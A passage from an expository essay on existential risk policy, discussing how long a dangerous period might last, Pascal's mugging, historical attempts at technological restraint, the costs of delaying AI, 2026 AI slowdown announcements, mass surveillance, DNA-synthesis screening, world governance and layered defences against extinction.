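The dangerous period also has to be fairly short. Under the formula in *High risk, low reward*, removing this century's risk gains about 324v if the risk stays at 1 in 6 for ten centuries and then drops to 1 in 10,000. The gain is only about 1.2v if the risk stays high for fifty centuries, because humanity will almost certainly die out before it reaches safety. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for her to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, she might as well enjoy the time she has.

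The largest claims for steering depend on the risk continuing to fall or staying very low, but it doesn't have to drop suddenly. If it is 1 in 6 this century and then halves every century, humanity has about a 70% chance of never destroying itself. Removing this century's risk would raise that to 84%.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Cutting the risk from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 means reducing it by a factor of about 1,700. Sagan thought the basic problem was that people had become powerful faster than they had become wise, and Ord hopes that humanity will grow more patient, prudent and united as it matures. Thorstad finds this short on detail. He points out that if a country with 5% of the world's people started to care equally about everyone, it would have only twenty times as many people to protect, far short of 1,700. His comparison is rough, because risk may not fall in proportion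 to concern. For example, a united world might ban a weapon that rival countries would have raced to build.

Economic growth offers a more precise mechanism. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, richer societies spend more on safety, and the risk eventually falls by about 0.4% a year. At that rate, the risk would take over 1,800 years to fall 1,700-fold, but it never stops falling, so the simulated society has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. Thorstad also doubts that real societies would spend as sensibly as such models assume, and the slow progress on pandemic prevention since Covid-19 supports his doubt.

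Other writers expect settling space to make humanity safer, and it would help against asteroids, since one asteroid can't hit two planets. Ord puts the total risk this century at one in six, but all natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000, so removing the natural risk would hardly change the total. A spacecraft could carry an engineered disease to Mars, and a hostile AI could follow the settlers there. Distance would better protect settlements around other stars, but people probably won't settle those for thousands of years.

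Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many separate questions. Relying on AI in this way would mean relying on the technology Ord considers most dangerous, and a bad authority could itself be an existential catastrophe.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave a reason to doubt that the present is so important. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a person alive today is among the million most influential is about one in a million trillion. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's argument assumes a long future. Parfit called the present the "most dangerous and decisive period" because those later people might never live. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the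 present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. A million people are 1 in 7,700 of that generation, so each member's chance of being among the million most influential is at least 1 in 77,000. Mogensen's reply shows that the time of perils isn't an absurd coincidence, but it gives no reason to think the risk will fall.

Growth is probably the best of these reasons, and it makes some fall in risk plausible. A lasting fall to 1 in 10,000 a century is a much more specific claim, and nobody has shown that it is likely. Defenders can answer that it doesn't need to be likely, because a 1% chance of the 1,667v case and a 99% chance that the risk stays at 1 in 6 every century still give an average gain of about 18v. However, a sceptic could just as well choose a chance of 0.01%, which would cut the average gain to about 1.2v. The average should also include futures that are long and miserable, which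 would lower it.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values can justify almost anything. In Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the reward is so large that the bargain looks good on average. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) describes a mugger who uses research on existential risk in the same way. If the future holds 10^16 lives, and your wallet has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving them, then handing it over saves ten lives on average. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with this way of calculating.

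A common reply is that the real probabilities aren't tiny. In *x risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that society should spend something on preventing global catastrophes unless it can be extremely confident they won't happen, perhaps putting the odds below one in a million. Few estimates of the risk from AI, pandemics or nuclear war are anywhere near that low.

But a catastrophe can be fairly likely while any one person has almost no chance of preventing it. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a $1,000 contribution to their programme would have about a 1 in 400 billion chance of averting a catastrophe. One taxpayer's contribution to a dam also makes almost no difference, but people don't treat that as a reason not to build it. A government should consider the whole programme, which on the same figures would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting the catastrophe.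 Agencies regularly pay to reduce much smaller risks.

This is a good defence of spending to protect people alive today. It is a weaker defence of spending to protect Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, because those also depend on humanity surviving for a billion years afterwards, and nobody knows whether the chance of that is one in ten or one in a trillion.

### Without the far future

Someone who gives no weight to the far future can still accept the arguments based on trial and error, the 820,000 deaths and cost-benefit analysis. She may also have reasons that the cost-benefit figures leave out. Many people want their children, their country or their life's work to outlast them, and extinction would defeat these hopes.

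Someone who cares only about people alive today would have somewhat different priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. The war itself would be a disaster for people alive today, so preventing it becomes more important. Refuges that help a few survivors rebuild civilisation become less important, because they would save only a small share of the living. A government could still build some if its citizens wanted them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

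She would have much less reason to accept large sacrifices for a small reduction in risk. If a safety measure delayed a cure for cancer by ten years, for example, its supporters would have to show that the measure was worth more to people alive today than getting the cure ten years sooner.

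## Slowing, refusing or reordering technologies

Steering away from dangerous technologies can delay benefits such as a cancer cure. How much a society gives up depends on whether it refuses a technology, postpones it, or allows it but tries to build protections first.

### Refusing a technology

In 2000 Bill Joy asked people to stop pursuing the most dangerous knowledge in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a choice he called relinquishment. He had considered building defences instead, but thought they would take too long and that a shield able to hunt down self-copying machines might also attack the living world. He knew relinquishment would be hard to check. In 1945 governments could keep bomb research in national laboratories and detect tests by their radioactivity, but companies everywhere would be developing the new technologies for profit. Inspectors would need access to company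 secrets, and scientists would have to report their colleagues.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared most of Joy's fears and disagreed with him mainly about how broad the refusal should be. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nobody can abandon nanotechnology as a whole, because it results from engineers in thousands of unconnected projects making things smaller. He also argued that a broad ban would deprive patients of new treatments and drive the work underground, where terrorists might be the only people with the expertise. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

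Bostrom also favours refusing particular technologies. He thinks it sensible to discourage research on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could need less energy and a smaller plant. It could make nuclear bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He doesn't favour ending all invention, which would be close to impossible, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

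Some people object that whatever can be built will be built, so refusing only changes who builds it. Bostrom claimed more narrowly in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A few historical cases test both claims.

### Three attempts at restraint

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally make bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared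 accidents did not happen.

The pause held partly because few laboratories had the technique, many depended on the same funder, and everyone expected it to end soon. Competition later strained the rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the government had approved it. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started again. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop for a while, but little evidence of whether they can refuse a technology permanently, which most of those involved never wanted to do.

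The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly planning to use the same techniques in weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was supposed to prevent that. President Nixon had renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and cheap germ weapons would mostly help weaker countries. Joy admired this decision because the Americans didn't wait for anyone else. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built its enormous programme anyway. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought the Americans were hiding their own work better. Inspections might have exposed the violation and corrected that belief. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system,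 but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets.

The treaty still did some good. The United States destroyed its stocks, and ending a weapons programme removes the risk of an accident in it. Whether partial compliance is enough depends on the technology. Bostrom notes that it may be enough for ozone-depleting chemicals, because small violations do little harm, but that a single breach could be fatal with self-copying robots.

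Human germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. An international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. Chinese guidelines forbade this but carried no serious penalties. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a court sent him to prison for three years.

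There seems to have been no confirmed case since. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies. Demand is also weak, because most couples who carry a disease gene can have their embryos tested and choose one without it. That could change, as American start-ups with wealthy backers announced research on editing embryos in 2025.

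Restraint seems to last longest when people give up little, when few people could do the work, and when a funder or a court can punish anyone who breaks the rules. Mirror bacteria research meets these conditions fairly well. The Soviet case shows how badly restraint can fail when a government can hide the work and suspects its rivals of doing the same. None of the three cases involved giving up anything as profitable as advanced AI, so they don't disprove Bostrom's claim about commercial technologies.

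### The unilateralist's curse

Many scientists could have edited an embryo in 2018, and it was enough for one of them to decide that it was a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose 20 groups could each carry out a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. In one of the paper's examples, 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one does so even though the other 19 decide against it.

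Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item most. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to be more reluctant to act alone. They can discuss the evidence together first, or each can demand a better case than usual. In the paper's model, every agent estimates the project's value with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit. If the true value is −1 and four agents each act whenever their own estimate is above zero, there is about a 50% chance that at least one makes the mistake of going ahead.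 Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold for four agents is 1 instead of zero, which cuts the chance of that mistake to about 9%. The higher threshold would seldom stop a project with a true value of +1, because there is still a 94% chance that at least one agent goes ahead.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If a worthwhile treaty needs 20 governments to ratify it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 64% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent to prevent harmful unilateral action can therefore also block worthwhile action.

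The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done good, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. Their model leaves out any bias that a whole group shares, such as a dislike of new ideas. In 1984, when most specialists blamed ulcers on stress and acid, the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they could inflame the stomach. He was right, and if he had been wrong he would mainly have harmed himself. The case for conformity is much stronger when a mistake would affect everyone and nobody could undo it.

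### What delay costs

Someone who delays a technology expects to build it eventually, so the value of waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. Some risks accumulate with time, since every year brings another chance of an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Other risks come from a transition that people go through once, such as the first use of a superintelligent AI, whether it happens this decade or in three hundred years. The main reason to wait is that better preparation can make a transition safer.

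If natural hazards were the only danger during a delay, even a very long delay would add little risk. Ord estimates the natural risk at 0.01% a century, so waiting a century would reduce the total risk if it cut a 1% transition risk to below 0.99%.

But people also face man-made dangers while they wait. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 3.5% a century. If the new technology would have eliminated those dangers, delaying it by a century couldn't be worthwhile even if the delay removed the whole 1% transition risk. If the transition risk is 10%, Ord's estimate for AI, the delay would have to remove more than a third of it. A one-year delay is much easier to justify, because it adds only about 0.035 percentage points of risk and would have to remove only about 1/300 of the 10%.

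Bostrom used part of this reasoning in 2002 to argue for getting superintelligence early. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could then help with other dangers, for example by speeding up defences against nanotechnology. This is a reason to hurry only if the transition is about as dangerous whenever it happens. If ten years of safety research would halve a 10% risk, waiting would remove 5 percentage points of risk and add 0.35.

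Delaying a useful technology can also let people die from causes other than catastrophes. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. Bostrom's 2002 paper puts the number of deaths worldwide at 150,000 a day. If a new technology could prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean about 5.5 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to save as many lives. This comparison probably overstates the harm of delay, since many of the people whom new medicine would save are old and would gain fewer years than a child who is spared a catastrophe.

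A temporary halt could also last longer than intended. Officials may be reluctant to end it because they can be blamed for the people killed by a dangerous technology they approve, while nobody can name the people who died waiting for a useful one. It therefore helps to decide in advance what would end the halt, as Berg's group did by planning the meeting at Asilomar.

Rivals who don't wait can turn a sensible delay into a mistake. Suppose a careful company's AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe if the company finishes it now and 0.5% if it waits a year, while a careless rival's AI carries a 3% risk. If waiting gives the rival a 20% chance of getting there first, the total risk is

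0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1%

and the company has gained nothing. If the rival's chance is any higher, waiting makes things worse.

However, people can overestimate their rivals. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start British work on the atomic bomb because he feared a German one. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had exaggerated the German threat. Many of his fellow scientists had also said they joined because of that threat, but they kept working after Germany surrendered.

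### Changing the order

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. In biology, for example, Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and better sensors, and delay anything that makes weapons easier to produce.

Reordering technologies could reduce risk even if every possible technology will eventually arrive. Suppose a weapon will arrive in 2035 and the defence against it in 2040, and each year without the defence carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over the five years is about 4.9%. Delaying the weapon by two years and bringing the defence forward by two would shrink the gap to one year and the risk to 1%. Bostrom points out that this doesn't solve the problem if the defence is far harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers would keep the advantage however advanced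 technology became.

*Differential technology development* (Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. For a laboratory that studies a deadly virus, a better containment cabinet would be a safety technology, a vaccine would be a defensive technology, and a harmless virus that behaves similarly would be a substitute. Governments have already done something similar with energy by supporting wind and solar power to replace fossil fuels. Sandbrink and colleagues think the approach suits governments and large charities best, because it requires good forecasts and enough money to change when a technology arrives.

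Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants engineers to keep building quickly but favour things that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air and secure software. His model is Switzerland, where mountains have helped people defend themselves and keep a decentralised government.

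Buterin and Bostrom disagree most about surveillance. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote includes it, though he hoped citizens would be able to watch the agencies that watched them. Buterin worries about any defence that concentrates power, and prefers tools that people can use without trusting a central authority. But he isn't sure such tools would be enough against superintelligent AI. In a 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if they needed more time.

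All of these proposals require someone to recognise a protective technology in advance, which can be difficult. Around 1930 engineers developed CFCs to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were a substitute, in Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, and they made refrigerators safer. Scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer only in 1974. More recently, AI safety researchers helped develop a way of training systems on people's ratings of their answers. This makes chatbots better behaved but also much more useful, and some critics think it sped up the race to build stronger ones.

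In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general difficulty of controlling a technology. While it is new, people can still change its course but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that it is hard to change.

A funder can still act without classifying every technology. Air filters are a fairly safe choice because they would be of little use to someone trying to start an epidemic. Bostrom would hesitate to speed up the development of machines that make DNA to order, because they help both vaccine developers and attackers. There are probably enough easy cases to justify spending more on protection, but deciding which useful research to slow down is much harder.

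### Slowing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Like the biologists' pause, the proposed ban has conditions for ending it. But Berg and his colleagues were asking their own field to stop, whereas most people who signed this statement had no AI project to give up.

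In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), the company says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment before it began, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart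 and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones.

By Ord's figures, waiting six weeks adds about 0.004 percentage points of other risks. The delay would be justified if it cut a 10% risk from AI by one part in 2,500, so a modest improvement in safety would be enough. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether safety has improved. The company says it is moving more than 100 people to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems. It also continued some smaller research projects, which will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. It released two new frontier models in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

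Amodei also wants legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making the next one more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he proposes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He would also let regulators block the training or use of very capable models that lack matching safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI proposed capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, OpenAI didn't say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

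Neither company wants to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei as calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a law that would ban superintelligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic is one of the rivals that other companies give as a reason not to wait, though it didn't create the competition by itself.

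An agreement between the companies might solve that problem, but it could be illegal. Competition law forbids cartels, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be allowed, according to UA.News. A law would remove the doubt, but President Trump opposes slowing down, as the Associated Press reported in September in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejects a slowdown, and his company profits from building AI data centres. The biologists of the 1970s had a government funder willing to enforce their rules, but Trump doesn't want any such rules for AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill.

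Until there is a law, each company decides for itself whether to delay. Amodei says Anthropic will wait longer if it hasn't met its safety standards by January. A second delay would be better evidence of restraint than the first, because Anthropic's rivals would have had more time to catch up.

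## Policing, world governance and protection against disaster

If someone builds a dangerous technology despite every attempt to prevent it, governments can still watch the people who might misuse it, agree with one another on limits, and prepare in case those measures fail.

### Watching everyone

To show how far policing could go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which one guard can look into any cell. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction, and software interprets the recordings in real time. If someone seems to be making a weapon, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation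 needs them. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government might use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He presents this as an amount the world could afford, but doesn't show that anyone could build the system for it. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year, though he thinks savings on crime, courts and prisons might cover it. The number of officers needed depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags each person once a year, and an officer spends five minutes on each alarm, about 234,000 officers have to be at work every day. If it wrongly flags each person once a day, that rises to 85 million.

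The system would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose each of Bostrom's 8,000 or so would-be destroyers makes one attempt, and the police have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. On average, eight would succeed. If every attempt used a glass-and-battery bomb, the world would lose about eight cities and civilisation would survive. If every attempt used a pathogen that could kill billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation, and the police would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of stopping them all.

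False positives would harm innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. In a milder version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. But such a list may miss the most capable attackers. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

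Bostrom says the system would take years to set up, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. A government could therefore build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. He also worries that it would help despots put down rebellions, and that people who felt watched would stop saying anything unusual. Engineers could design it to run only when several independent bodies agree, but that would not protect against a ruler who controls all of them. Bostrom does not decide whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

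### Tyranny without end

Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of people's lives. The main ones of the twentieth century either fell or became less repressive within a few decades, and the economist Bryan Caplan asks in a post on Econlib (2005) whether this was inevitable or lucky. Hitler lost a war after twelve years in power, while the Soviet and Chinese governments killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks such a regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. Contact with freer countries weakens that commitment, but a regime that cuts off contact falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government could avoid both problems because it would have no rivals.

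In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That is about 0.5% a century. A tyranny that ended after a thousand years wouldn't necessarily be an existential catastrophe, because most of humanity's future might still lie ahead, but a permanent one would be. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that Ord also treats dystopias as a form of existential risk.

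Caplan's "particularly scary scenario" is that exaggerated warnings of doom become the excuse for world government. Whether surveillance is worth this danger depends on how much it would lower the risk of catastrophe and how much it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century. If surveillance halved that chance, it would remove about 1.7 percentage points of risk. But if it also raised the chance of a permanent tyranny from 0.5% to 3%, it would add 2.5 points and leave humanity worse off. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect, which is a strong reason not to build a surveillance system that might be impossible to dismantle.

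One reader of the 2005 post worried that a world ruler's subjects would have nowhere to flee. Another replied that the ruler would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. The lack of an escape seems more important, since a ruler can use domestic enemies as the excuse, as Stalin did.

### Screening DNA orders

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and closer monitoring of companies that supply DNA. DNA-synthesis screening is the most developed measure of this kind. Laboratories often order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want made. The company compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

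Many companies already screen orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of one such company, asks Congress to make screening compulsory. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it can win customers from those that don't.

The United States has now made screening compulsory for part of the market. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy for anyone who receives federal money for life-science research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what it requires:

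- These researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code), check who their customers are and report suspicious orders.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

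The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who receive no federal money, and a later president could change it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the agency in charge will get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that people can alter a pathogen's DNA without ordering a synthetic copy.

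Congress could cover private buyers by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In Britain, screening is voluntary under guidance the government published in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act that needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments.

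No single country can close the market. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the United States could spread screening through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to meet its standards to sell there.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have about a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which companies don't screen would go to one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want public information to leave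 attackers unsure which companies screen.

AI could make dangerous DNA orders harder to recognise, because it can redesign a protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything in the databases. Screening programs will need regular improvement, and even good ones won't stop a person who collects a pathogen from an infected animal. But screening costs far less than watching everyone, and a government can easily repeal a screening requirement that doesn't work.

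### What a world authority could stop

Global governance could address dangers that more policing at home wouldn't, such as "safe first strike", where each government has a reason to attack before the other does. Bostrom thinks more policing could even make war worse, because governments that control their people well can raise more taxes and soldiers. A world authority that was powerful enough could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, send inspectors to check, and keep some weapons itself in case any country cheated.

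In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, a world authority could make every country cut its emissions. Against easily made weapons, it would help mainly by forcing reluctant countries to police their own people, since one careless country could let a pathogen spread to all the others. It would help least against disasters caused by an honest scientific mistake. Bostrom defines these as mistakes that even well-coordinated people would make, and a world authority might make them everywhere at once.

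Nuclear arms control shows how much governments can achieve without a world authority. In 1946 the United States proposed an international agency to control dangerous atomic work, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the two sides never agreed. Later, less ambitious treaties did better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably deserves some of the credit. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

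The two largest nuclear powers also accepted inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side sent inspectors to check that the other had complied. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty that limited their long-range weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

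This history supports both hope and Bostrom's pessimism. Treaties helped limit the number of nuclear states and warheads, but they lasted only as long as each government thought them worth keeping. Bostrom points out that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, even though everyone involved accepted that the threat was real.

*The Time of Perils* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that several theories of international relations predict a "world system of governance", meaning institutions and norms that settle disputes and reduce competition for security, and that this would significantly reduce extinction risk. Such a system needn't be a single government, so it may avoid the strongest objections, which are to a world state. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* says that people harmed by a world government's policies could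 not move to another country, and that voters would know even less about what it does than about what their national governments do. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further, claiming that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk. A writer for the Independent Institute adds that governments created the threat of nuclear war.

These objections are persuasive against giving one body control of all the world's weapons and police, but much weaker against a treaty that covers one technology and lets its members leave. However, the 1987 missile treaty ended when a member used its right to leave.

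### Agreements on AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor could find problems that a company had missed, but if the company ignored them, the accord would give the government no power to stop it.

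Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either government inspect the other's laboratories or punish the other for breaking a promise.

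Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting missiles, because a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks. But training the strongest models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, so a treaty could begin by counting them. ChinaTalk proposes DNA screening as an easier subject for the talks, because it would cost AI developers almost nothing and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. Screening wouldn't make AI much safer, but it would limit what someone could do with an AI-designed pathogen.

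### Three layers of protection

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction from a given danger is

p = c × g × e

- c is the chance that a catastrophe starts.
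- g is the chance that it becomes global once it has started.
- e is the chance that it kills everyone once it is global.

If these are 10%, 10% and 1%, the chance of extinction is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Halving any one of them halves that chance to 0.005%, even though halving c removes five percentage points and halving e removes only half a point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend finding out which number is cheapest to halve. Hardly anything could stop the damage from spreading after a large asteroid hit, so the money for that danger should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. For most dangers, the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out, so a large budget should cover all three.

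Some layers are more useful than others to people alive today. In the example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% (10% × 10%). Halving c or g cuts that to 0.5%, but halving e leaves it at 1%, because resilience works only after the catastrophe has become global.

The formula also treats each danger separately, although one disaster can disable the defences against another. In 1977 a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands forced aircraft to land at a smaller airport on Tenerife. Parked planes blocked the taxiway there, so others had to taxi on the runway, where two jumbo jets collided, killing 583 people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession could similarly cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone.

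### Catching and slowing a pandemic

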